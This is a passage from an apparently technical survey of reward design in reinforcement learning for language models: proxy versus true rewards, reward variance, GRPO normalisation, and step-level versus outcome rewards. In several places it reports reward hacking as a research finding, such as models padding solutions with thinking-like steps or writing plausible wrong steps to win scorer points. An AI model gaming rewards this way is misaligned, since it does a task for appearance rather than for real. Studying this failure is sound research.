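The next theorem shows that, for any starting policy and N possible answers, some perfectly accurate reward raises the true score arbitrarily slowly, while another reward with an accuracy of at most 2/N raises it quickly. With 1,000 possible answers, 2/N is 0.2%. The inaccurate reward places one excellent answer far above the rest and ranks the rest in reverse order. Training moves towards the excellent answer, so the order of the others hardly matters. In a more general version, the two rewards can have almost any accuracies and either can be the faster one, so the theorem doesn't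 imply that accurate rewards are worse.

The last theorem shows that the better reward can depend on the starting policy. Suppose one reward singles out an excellent answer A and another singles out an equally excellent answer B. A model that often writes A and almost never writes B learns quickly from the reward for A and slowly from the reward for B. The reverse is true for a model that often writes B and almost never writes A.

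All three theorems assume exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples. The two comparisons between rewards also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each answer. In a neural network, learning about one answer changes the probabilities of others.

### An early lead over the true reward

Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement so that they could compute the true reward. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on example answers. They then trained five reward models on ArmoRM's rankings of answer pairs. Some pairs came from Pythia and others from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers. A sixth proxy was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which kept the ranking of answers to each prompt but shrank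 the gaps between their scores.

Pythia then trained on UltraFeedback prompts with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Each reward had three runs of six epochs. The table shows the true reward and four of the six proxies:

| Training reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
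|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from Pythia | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half the pairs from Pythia | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, no pairs from Pythia | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the ArmoRM score more than training on ArmoRM, the true reward, did. Two epochs in this software are one pass over the 8,284 training prompts. The version with shrunken gaps did significantly worse than less accurate proxies. With longer training, the ArmoRM score levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall because of reward hacking. There was no sign that training on a proxy produced a better final policy.

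After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.834 with the gain in true reward. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.940, while accuracy alone had a negative correlation. These correlations are based on only six proxies, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to learn from. The correlation for variance fell to 0.409 with the smaller Pythia-1B, and to 0.391 with a different model as the true reward.

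It fell to 0.259 when they fine-tuned Pythia-1B on the same data as the reward models. The five trained proxies then had similar variances (0.685 to 0.755), which left little difference to predict. All five variances were still far above the true reward's 0.317, and the early lead over the true reward was larger than in the main experiment.

The proxies learned from ArmoRM's own rankings, so their advantage did not come from outside knowledge of the task, as LaRe's may have. The experiment shows one way that training on a proxy can work better than training on the true reward. But it does not test decomposed feedback, because ArmoRM and the proxies all gave one score to each finished answer. It also has no baseline trained on a dense version of the true reward. Experiments with process reward models, which score the steps within an answer, come closer to testing decomposed feedback.

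### Rescaling the true reward

Razin and colleagues tried multiplying the true reward by a constant in preliminary experiments, and it did not change the trends. Doubling every reward quadruples the variance, which could help if low variance slows training, but they point out that scaling also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples.

Razin and colleagues had already normalised the rewards behind the variances in the table. They divided each reward by its standard deviation over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts, so the total variance was 1. A reward variance of 0.256 therefore means that only about a quarter of the variance in ArmoRM's scores was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, which doesn't help a model choose between two answers. For the proxy trained only on Pythia's pairs, the share within prompts was 63%. Dividing by the standard deviation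 therefore left the true reward with smaller differences between answers to the same prompt than the proxy had.

Razin and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison on Pythia-1B, dividing each reward by the square root of its average variance within prompts. The correlation with the true gain fell from 0.409 to 0.279 for the original variance, and from 0.892 to 0.808 for variance combined with accuracy. They conclude that the relationship persists, but the drop suggests that the scale of the rewards explained some of it.

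GRPO goes further and divides by each prompt's standard deviation. In the three-answer example, this would cut the rough proxy's initial lead over the true reward from 66% to less than 3%. Training on the accurate proxy would still be slow, because its only large gap involves an answer that the model almost never writes.

Researchers disagree about how much this division helps. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that the division can speed up convergence by adapting the step size to each prompt, while *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that it amplifies noise on prompts with low reward variance. In experiments for *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved answers when the rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

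Normalisation is therefore most promising when the true reward is exact. Razin and colleagues ran GRPO only with publicly available reward models, not with the true reward, so their results don't show whether normalising rewards within each prompt would have removed the proxy's early lead.

#### Changing the gaps or the prompts

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) changes the gaps between rewards instead of their scale. Its method maximizes the variance of the rewards while keeping their average the same, staying within the allowed range and never reversing the order of any two answers. If the range is 0 to 1 and four equally likely answers have rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the new rewards are 1, 1, 0.2 and 0. The variance rises from 0.0125 to 0.2075, but the best two answers now tie.

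Yang and colleagues report that training was significantly more efficient than with ordinary GRPO. Because GRPO already corrects for the scale of rewards, the improvement probably comes from the changed pattern of gaps between them. The adjusted rewards are close to pass or fail, which they suggest indirectly explains why simple rule-based rewards succeed.

One can also train on the true reward but favor prompts with high reward variance. *MMR1* (2025) proves that a prompt's expected contribution to learning has a lower bound proportional to its reward variance. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) cites the cube-root theorem to justify giving more samples to high-variance prompts. A model trained this way would be a stronger baseline than the one in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

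### A proxy that wins with lower variance

A proxy can also win when its initial variance is lower than the true reward's. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, consider a model that often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives the best one. For example:

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
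| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0.91 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Bad | 0.08 | −1 | −1 |

The average true reward is 0.658, and the best and mediocre answers both score above it. Training pushes each of them up in proportion to its probability times its lead over the average, which is 0.01 × 0.342 = 0.0034 for the best answer and 0.91 × 0.142 = 0.129 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer's push is 38 times as strong, so it crowds out the best one. Once the model writes almost only the mediocre answer, the reward variance is close to zero and progress stalls.

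With the proxy, the average reward is −0.98 and only the best answer scores above it, so the model moves towards that answer. Let p be the best answer's starting probability. Shang and colleagues prove that getting close to the maximum true reward takes time at least proportional to p^(−14/13) when training on the true reward, and at most proportional to 1/p when training on the proxy. If p is small enough, training on the true reward can therefore take arbitrarily longer.

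The proxy outperformed the true reward despite its lower initial variance (0.040 versus 0.239), so choosing the reward with the higher initial variance would have been a mistake here. Shang and colleagues explain that the true reward is slow because its variance collapses during training, while the proxy's does not.

The timing is also the reverse of that in the Pythia experiment. Training on the true reward soon brings the score to about 0.8. Training on the proxy lowers the score slightly at first, because the proxy doesn't distinguish mediocre answers from bad ones, and produces the higher score only later. The true reward would therefore look better than the proxy in a short experiment but worse in a moderately longer one.

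The theorem assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified policy in which changing one answer's score doesn't affect the others. If raising the mediocre answer's score lowers the best answer's score, the model may never reach the best answer. But rewarding the mediocre answer can help if the two are very similar. As with Sorg and colleagues' bounded agents, the value of the proxy depends on the learner's limitation, which here is the training method.

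### Accuracy against usefulness

Before these theorems, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones. Shang and colleagues later trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tried a version of accuracy that does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the overrated answer still scores below the language model's average, since training will not favour that answer. This version usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

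High variance does not make up for low accuracy, though. Razin and colleagues also tested four publicly available reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting model, and the scores it gave rose the most during training. But it was the least accurate on the models' own answers and never produced the largest gain in true reward. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) overstates the results of Razin and colleagues when it summarises them as showing that variance matters more than accuracy.

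The same tests give mixed support to the theorem about starting policies. A different reward model performed best for each of the three language models with about one billion parameters, although one led by only 0.176 to 0.173. For the three language models with about three billion parameters, the same reward model always performed best.

How much accuracy matters also depends on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy test strongly predicts best-of-N results, while RLHF results also depend on whether the reward model and the language model come from the same family. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three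 reward models performed similarly in best-of-N, but language models trained on two of them soon began reward hacking.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained language models of up to eight billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks. A judge, also a language model, checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the results. They used different judges for training and scored the trained models with three expensive reference judges. On the medical tasks, GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference judges more than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained with it scored 0.37, against 0.46 for the model trained with Grok 4.20.

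Very poor judges did harm. The smallest model fell well below its starting score when it trained with the weak judge LFM2 24B. Plesner and colleagues used GRPO, which normalises rewards for each prompt, but agreement was still not a reliable guide. Training with the reference judges would have cost too much, so the study doesn't show whether any cheap judge beats them. It doesn't test decomposition either, because every judge used the same criteria.

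### Partial credit for whole answers

Splitting an answer's score into parts can raise reward variance. Suppose a program has to pass ten tests, and a model's attempts each pass between two and seven. If the model is rewarded only for passing all ten, every attempt gets 0, so the variance is zero and the model learns nothing. Rewarding the share of tests passed instead gives the attempts different scores, from 0.2 to 0.7.

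*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), from Meta, fills similar gaps without splitting the score. It uses a checker to separate right from wrong answers to maths problems, and a reward model to rank the answers within each group. Training on both beat training on either alone. However, the checker rewards only the outcome, so the combination beat sparse feedback with extra information from the reward model.

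Shang and colleagues tested partial credit directly by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once. One instruction might be to start the response with a verb. The true reward was 1 if the model followed both instructions and 0 otherwise. The decomposed reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed.

When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both, and faster. An answer that follows only the easier instruction is mediocre in the theorem's sense, and partial credit encourages such answers. When the two instructions were about equally hard at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

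The starting probabilities did not determine the outcome in every case. In some runs where one instruction was much easier than the other, the model learned both quickly with partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. Shang and colleagues also cite work by Sun and colleagues on tasks where the starting model almost never gives a fully correct answer. On those tasks, training on partial credit before switching to the all-or-nothing reward worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

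## Step-by-step rewards against final-answer rewards in language models

Shang and colleagues gave partial credit to finished answers. Developers can also score each step of the reasoning within an answer, usually with a process reward model. Most of this research concerns maths problems and simulated errands, where a program can check the result. The ground-truth reward in these tasks is the outcome reward, which is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The baseline is a model trained on that reward alone.

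### One score for thousands of tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a long solution can contain thousands of them. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training makes the mistake more likely along with the rest of the answer. Mistakes are more common in wrong answers than in right ones, so the average update still makes them less likely. But the shared credit is noisy, so training needs many samples to average out the noise.

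Hard problems cause a separate difficulty. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, point out that GRPO learns nothing from the rewards when all the sampled answers to a problem score the same. If the model is right with probability p, all G answers in a group get the same score with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

The chance that all eight answers in a group are wrong is less than 1% if the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, but 92% if it has a 1% chance. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B got no reward on 45.6% of the problems. After one pass of GRPO training, the share was still 39.9%. On a harder set, it fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%.

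Early actions can also lose credit when an agent acts over many turns. *SPA-RL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for PPO, an algorithm that learns a value function alongside the policy. In the paper's idealised case, the value estimates provide no new information until the episode ends, and an action's credit is multiplied by a constant factor for each later step. If the factor is 0.95, the first of 30 actions gets 23% as much credit as the last. An accurate value function would reduce this problem, because its estimate would change as soon as the agent made progress or a mistake.

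### Where step scores come from

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the original method uses human labels. People mark each step of a solution as right or wrong, and a model learns to predict the mark from the problem and the steps so far. If the model gives a step a probability r of being right, its loss is −log r for a right step and −log(1 − r) for a wrong one. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the step is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. The labels record whether a step is correct, not whether it helps, so a step that only restates the question still counts as right.

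#### The change in the chance of success

One can instead measure how much a step changes the chance of reaching the right answer. The software stops a solution partway and has a model finish it ten times. If three of the ten continuations are right, the estimated chance is 0.3. The software then adds the next step and repeats the test. If six continuations are now right, the step has moved the chance from 0.3 to 0.6, and its score is +0.3. A complete solution might look like this:

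| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the right equation | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Restate the question | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Make a sign error | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Find and fix the error | 0.1 | 0.7 | +0.6 |
| Give the right answer | 0.7 | 1 | +0.3 |

The scores add up to 0.7, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.3. If the answer had been wrong, they would have added up to −0.3. Padding the solution with extra steps does not raise either total. As with potential-based shaping, subtracting the constant 0.3 leaves the best policy unchanged, provided the estimated chances stay fixed.

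The estimates are noisy, however. The standard error of the +0.3 is about 0.21 with ten continuations at each point. Using 100 reduces it to about 0.07, but scoring this one solution would then take 500 continuations, so developers often train a model to predict the chances instead. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) notes that scores calculated from actual continuations are less vulnerable to reward hacking than those from a learned model.

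Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, use the logarithm of the ratio between the two chances, which is 0.69 for a move from 0.3 to 0.6. They avoid sampling continuations by comparing the probability the model assigns to each token with and without the reference answer in its prompt, which gives the same ratio by Bayes' theorem. A move from 0.01 to 0.02 also scores 0.69, so the logarithm gives much more weight to early progress on hard problems than the simple difference does.

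#### Scores from a model trained on outcomes

A model that has learned only to tell right answers from wrong ones can also provide step scores. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, which introduced a method called PRIME. They keep one copy of a language model fixed and train a second copy on the final results. The score of a token is

β · log(probability under the trained copy / probability under the fixed copy),

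and training makes the sum of these scores high for right answers and low for wrong ones. If β is 0.05, a token that the trained copy finds twice as likely scores about 0.035. Like return decomposition, the method splits a single label per answer into many credits. Wang and colleagues use return decomposition itself, with a credit model built on a language model.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the reasoning of a model trained on outcomes must contain information about the steps when the model's predictions are accurate, the result is hard to guess by a shortcut, and the correctness of the steps largely determines the result. If wrong answers were longer than right ones, for instance, the model could use the shortcut of predicting the result from length alone.

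*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar ratio but trains on example answers instead of outcomes, comparing the trained model with a half-trained version of itself. In one example, the researchers changed a correct pay calculation to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The wrong digit received a low score, while the scores of most other tokens barely changed.

### Early results and DeepSeek's objections

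*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of step and final-answer feedback on grade-school maths. Feedback on final answers produced about as many right answers as feedback on steps, and needed less labelling. But the final-answer reward doesn't measure reasoning, and to get that right as well, the researchers needed step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Their best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of the solutions with right answers, compared with 14.0% for the previous best.

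A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) reported a clear advantage for step labels in a different kind of test. A fixed language model wrote many answers to each MATH problem, and a reward model scored them and picked one. They did not train a policy on the scores. With 1,860 answers per problem, a reward model trained on human step labels picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems, against 72.4% for a model trained on outcomes.

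Those two reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained reward models on identical sets of solutions, using a large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels gave significantly better results at every amount of data. Part of the gain came from catching solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The large model's labels for whole solutions also worked better than labels based only on checking the final answer.

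In its 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek explained why it had given up on process reward models. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to tell whether a step is right because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels did not scale. A learned scorer also leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources. DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers, the use Lightman and colleagues had tested, but found that in large-scale training the benefit did not justify the extra resources.

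Developers have since returned to step rewards for agents. For example, *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric to score how well a coding agent verified its work along the way. The trained agent solved 69.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs.

### Faster training on maths problems

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma models with two and nine billion parameters on the change in the chance of success in *Rewarding Progress*. They measured this change with a second model, called the prover, which finishes the partial solutions. In each update, a step's weight is

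Q + α · A,

where Q is the policy's own chance of success after the step, A is the change in the prover's chance, and α sets the balance.

If the prover is the policy itself, the extra term only rescales the average update, so training moves in the same direction as with the outcome reward. A prover that solves every problem or none gives no information about a step, because its chance of success stays near 1 or 0 whatever the step. Setlur and colleagues found that a moderately better version of the policy, such as one that picks the best of four answers, worked well as the prover.

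On MATH problems, training on these rewards was five to six times as sample-efficient as training on outcomes, and accuracy was more than six percentage points higher. However, the scorer must first learn from many sampled continuations, a step the outcome-trained agent doesn't need.

PRIME avoids this preparation because its scorer learns from the same answers as the policy and keeps learning throughout training. Cui and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on maths and coding problems. PRIME needed 40% of the steps to reach the same training reward as training with the outcome reward alone, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. The saving in computing time is smaller because each PRIME step also includes running and updating the scorer.

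### Gains for agents that act over many turns

Wang and colleagues tested their method, SPA, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Llama-3.2-3B first learned by imitating experts, then trained with PPO:

| Training | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 73.1% |
| PPO, final reward | 73.9% |
| SPA, progress scores only | 77.6% |
| SPA, reward for executable actions only | 77.6% |
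| SPA, both | 79.1% |

The full method beat PPO by 5.2 points, but the test has only 134 tasks, so the gap is seven tasks. A reward for choosing actions that the simulator can carry out did as well on its own as the progress scores did, and using both solved two more tasks. The progress model also learned from episodes that the PPO baseline did not use. Wang and colleagues compare final success rates, not how fast the agents learned.

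#### Exploring with one reward and learning from another

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, built step scores in the same way but did not let them decide the final policy. Their method repeats a short cycle:

1. A copy of the agent trains on the step scores for three updates.
2. The copy attempts the tasks, and the software labels its attempts with the true outcome reward.
3. The original agent trains on outcome rewards for three updates. One-eighth of its data comes from the copy's most successful attempts and the rest from its own.

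Liu and colleagues ran each setting three times on ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. All agents trained for 150 updates with the same amount of data per update:

| Qwen2.5 model and algorithm | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, RSPO | WebShop, outcome only | WebShop, RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 69.0% | 74.7% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| 1.5B, PPO | 68.0% | 76.6% | 57.3% | 69.3% |
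| 1.5B, GiGPO | 88.8% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| 7B, GRPO | 78.4% | 80.2% | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| 7B, PPO | 80.7% | 83.1% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| 7B, GiGPO | 92.4% | 95.3% | 75.3% | 77.3% |

RSPO helped in all 12 comparisons, although many of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. The count of 150 updates also leaves out the copy's updates. In a control experiment on WebShop, the copy trained on outcome rewards instead of step scores, with everything else unchanged. The small GRPO agent then reached only 64.1%, no better than the baseline, so the extra updates alone don't explain the gain. Agents trained with RSPO also returned to the same situations less often, which suggests that the step scores helped by widening exploration.

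The table also shows how much the algorithm matters. GiGPO uses the outcome reward to calculate separate credit for each turn, without a learned scorer. For the small model on ALFWorld, switching from GRPO to GiGPO added almost 20 points, while adding RSPO to GRPO added less than six.

#### Matching successful episodes

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, apply a related idea to robots. Their method compares how often an action in a given situation appears in successful and failed episodes, and trains on

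outcome reward + λ · log(frequency in successes / frequency in failures),

with a cap on the size of the logarithm. If an action appears in 30% of successes and 10% of failures, the logarithm is 1.10. In practice, a classifier that learns to separate the two groups estimates the ratio, and it keeps learning as new episodes arrive.

Tsao and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the outcome reward. This holds because an agent that once succeeded from some point can do so again. Text generation is deterministic in this sense, since adding a given token to a given text always has the same result. But long solutions rarely repeat each other word for word, so applying the method to language models would depend on how well the classifier generalises. Tsao and colleagues leave this application to future work.

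One of their robot policies, π₀, is built on a vision-language model and has 3.3 billion parameters. On four simulated tasks where it initially succeeded 10% to 30% of the time, the method reached 90% success in about half as many steps as training on the outcome reward alone. On a real robot arm, the method reached more than 80% success on three tasks, while outcome-only training produced no improvement on two of them. When outcome-only training stalls like this, the method improves final performance as well as speed, at least within the time available.

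### Is outcome feedback harder in principle?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from step feedback by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. Researchers had worried that the gap might be exponential, because differences between policies multiply with each step. If a new policy is twice as likely to choose each action in a 20-step solution as the policy that collected the data, it is about a million times as likely to produce the whole solution, so the data will hardly ever contain it.

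Jia and colleagues show that the data need only cover individual steps, not whole solutions. This means that no policy under consideration may take any action in a given situation vastly more often than that combination appears in the data. The theorem applies to learning from a fixed dataset and concerns the number of examples needed, not computing time.

A polynomial gap can still be large. If it grew with the square of the number of steps, a 20-step solution could need 400 times as much data. The speed-ups of two to six times in the experiments are therefore compatible with the theorem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a gap of n/log n for learning to verify solutions of n steps, which is also compatible. Step labels cut the number of examples by a factor of about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. This gap disappears if all the candidate models produce the same distribution of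 intermediate steps.

The coverage assumption is least plausible on very hard problems. If a model almost never takes the step that leads to a solution, its own data hardly cover that step, and the theorem guarantees little. Step scores could help most on such problems.

Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy, which measures how much better an action is than that policy's average, can serve as an optimal process reward. Computing advantages, as progress rewards do, requires a checker or the ability to finish partial solutions. Since advantages are calculated from outcomes, they add no new facts about the task. Jia and colleagues conclude that any measured gap between step-by-step and final-answer rewards is probably due to limitations of the algorithms. GiGPO's large lead over GRPO with the same outcome reward fits that view.

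### How step rewards fail

One weakness lies in how the scores combine. A single error can ruin a solution, but adding up the scores lets good steps make up for it:

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.51 | 0.8 |
| One fatal error | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| Same error, two padded steps | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.1 |

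The sum scores both wrong answers above the sound one, and padding widens the gap. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports this kind of hacking in training. The scorer gave high marks to steps that looked like thinking, so the model wrote more of them and fewer steps that solved anything. Subtracting a baseline could cause the opposite problem. One version penalised answers with more steps, and the model learned to put everything into one very long step.

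The proposed remedy is to judge an answer by its worst step. Training on the lowest step score matched the accuracy of training on checked answers in about 30% of the training steps, while training on the sum of the scores collapsed early. Multiplying the scores also penalises a fatal error, but it favours short answers. Ten steps that score 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, while three have a product of 0.86.

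Neither rule helps if the scorer gives a high mark to a wrong step. Agrawal and colleagues trained a model on the product of its step scores, without the final-answer reward. The scores rose quickly while the share of right answers hardly moved. On a geometry problem, for example, the model wrote a tidy series of plausible steps that ended in a wrong answer. An independent scorer exposed the problem:

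| Trained on | Score from the training scorer | Score from an independent scorer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The problems in this test were very hard for the model. The independent scorer rated VeriGate's reasoning higher, but VeriGate didn't produce more correct answers on these problems.

A step can also be useful only in moderation. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on final results plus rewards for good habits, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting. After 30 updates, the reward for habits was still rising, but the reward for results was falling. The agent kept gathering evidence and often ran out of turns before committing to a result. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern on WebShop when they trained only on step scores. The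 success rate rose and then fell, although the scores kept improving.

Agents may also stop too soon. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) studied tasks where an agent must collect several facts from websites. Rewarding partial answers made agents less likely to give up without answering, but it could reward them for submitting a neat answer with facts missing.

### Gates, fading weights and checked facts

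VeriGate uses step scores only if every sampled answer to a problem is wrong. If some answers are right and others wrong, it is identical to GRPO. Otherwise, each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, normalised across the group of answers. Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH and tested it on six sets of maths problems. Averaging their results gives:

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
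|---|---|
| Final answer, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Final answer, Dr. GRPO (a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, always | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers fail | 26.7% |
| Separate step credits, always | 21.7% |
| Separate step credits, only when all answers fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

The gate accounted for most of the improvement. Both forms of step score lowered performance without it, but even the crude product slightly outperformed GRPO once the gate was added. VeriGate beat GRPO by 3.0 points and Dr. GRPO by 1.2. With the 7B model, it beat GRPO by 1.6 points.

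The improvements of about 20% and 12% that Agrawal and colleagues report are averages of relative gains. On one set of 30 problems, for example, the 7B model went from two right answers to three, which counts as a 50% gain. The step scores also came from a 7B maths model, so the 1.5B model had help from a larger model that the baselines lacked. These gains are in final accuracy, but VeriGate also reduced the number of problems without any right answer faster than GRPO did.

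The normalisation protects against some reward hacking, because a habit that raises every step credit for a problem by the same amount doesn't change the advantages. It doesn't protect against padding in only some of the answers. Ten mediocre steps that score 0.5 each give the first step a credit of 5, while four good steps that score 0.9 each give it 3.6. The scorer is also less reliable on harder problems, where VeriGate uses it most.

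Another remedy is to fade out the step reward. In the video-editing study, reducing its weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented the late collapse. The average score was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for the outcome reward alone, so the step reward added almost nothing to the final score.

#### Checking intermediate results

A program can sometimes check intermediate results, which removes the need for a learned scorer. In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) collected correct solutions from several strong models and extracted the intermediate results they agreed on, about seven per problem. The step reward is the share of these results that appear in an answer. They combined it with the final-answer reward by averaging the two, taking the larger, or training on one and then the other.

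Most, but not all, of the results improved on outcome-only training. With GRPO and a four-billion-parameter model, training on the two rewards in turn raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 54.4% to 62.4% but lowered it on grade-school problems from 92.1% to 83.0%. With an eight-billion-parameter model, averaging the rewards lowered MATH accuracy from 76.0% to 73.2%. The outcome-only baseline also had no access to the strong models' solutions.

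Averaging the two rewards encouraged long answers. On hard problems, the average length rose from 1,761 tokens to 5,755 for the smaller model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Taking the larger of the two rewards instead kept the average to 2,428 tokens. This removes the incentive to list more facts after a correct answer, but a wrong answer that contains every listed fact still earns the full reward of 1.

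Software can also check an agent's intermediate progress on a website by inspecting the underlying database. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent, with fewer than ten million parameters, on simulated sites. The agent received a reward for completing the task and smaller rewards for verified progress, which it lost if it undid that progress. It succeeded on 58.7% of tasks, compared with 42.6% without the progress rewards. These rewards resemble potential-based shaping, except that an agent keeps its partial credit if it stops halfway.

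#### Does progress predict success?

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) measures progress as the share of subgoals that an agent has verifiably met after each step. An agent that has met three of four subgoals scores 0.75 but still fails the task. Progress scores are therefore useful as a training reward only if agents with higher scores are more likely to finish the task.

Yan and colleagues tested this for maths. They calculated how often a right answer contains a larger share of the agreed intermediate results than a wrong one, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. The figure was 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 74% for MiniMax-M2 and 66% for GPT-5.2, all of which had supplied solutions for the benchmark. It was 63% for DeepSeek-V4-pro, which had not. Even verified intermediate results are a fairly weak guide to whether the final answer is right, especially for a model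 whose solutions did not help define them.

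## How to tell a real gain from a flawed comparison

Agents trained on learned credits, step scores or generated reward code have sometimes outscored agents trained on the true reward. In many of those experiments, the two agents also differed in their settings, what they knew about the task or how much training went into them. Any of these differences, or luck, can produce a higher score even if splitting up the reward didn't help.

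### Advantages hidden in the set-up

Researchers usually know their own method far better than the baseline and spend longer tuning it. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) show how this can mislead, using Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft. They presented a plain Q-learning agent with a neural network as a new algorithm called DeepQ. It seemed much better than the standard DQN, but DQN was using settings tuned for another task and improved greatly once they retuned it. They advise trying at least the same number of settings for every method. For a dense-truth baseline, those settings should include the discount factor.

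Changing one setting can reverse a ranking. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of tests for safe reinforcement learning, three methods earned rewards between 25 and 34 on one task, behind a fourth method. Lowering the limit on how far each PPO update can move the policy raised their rewards to about 81, which put them ahead of the fourth. Scores can also depend on the implementation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran three public implementations of the policy-gradient algorithm TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205.

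A proxy can also bring in knowledge that the baseline lacks, as LaRe's factors do, or depend on a search whose training runs nobody counts. A search uses extra experience, and choosing its best result favours lucky runs. Suppose someone tests 16 rewards that are exactly as good as the true one, training one agent on each. If these agents average 10,000 with a standard deviation of 1,500, the best of the 16 will score about 12,600 by luck alone.

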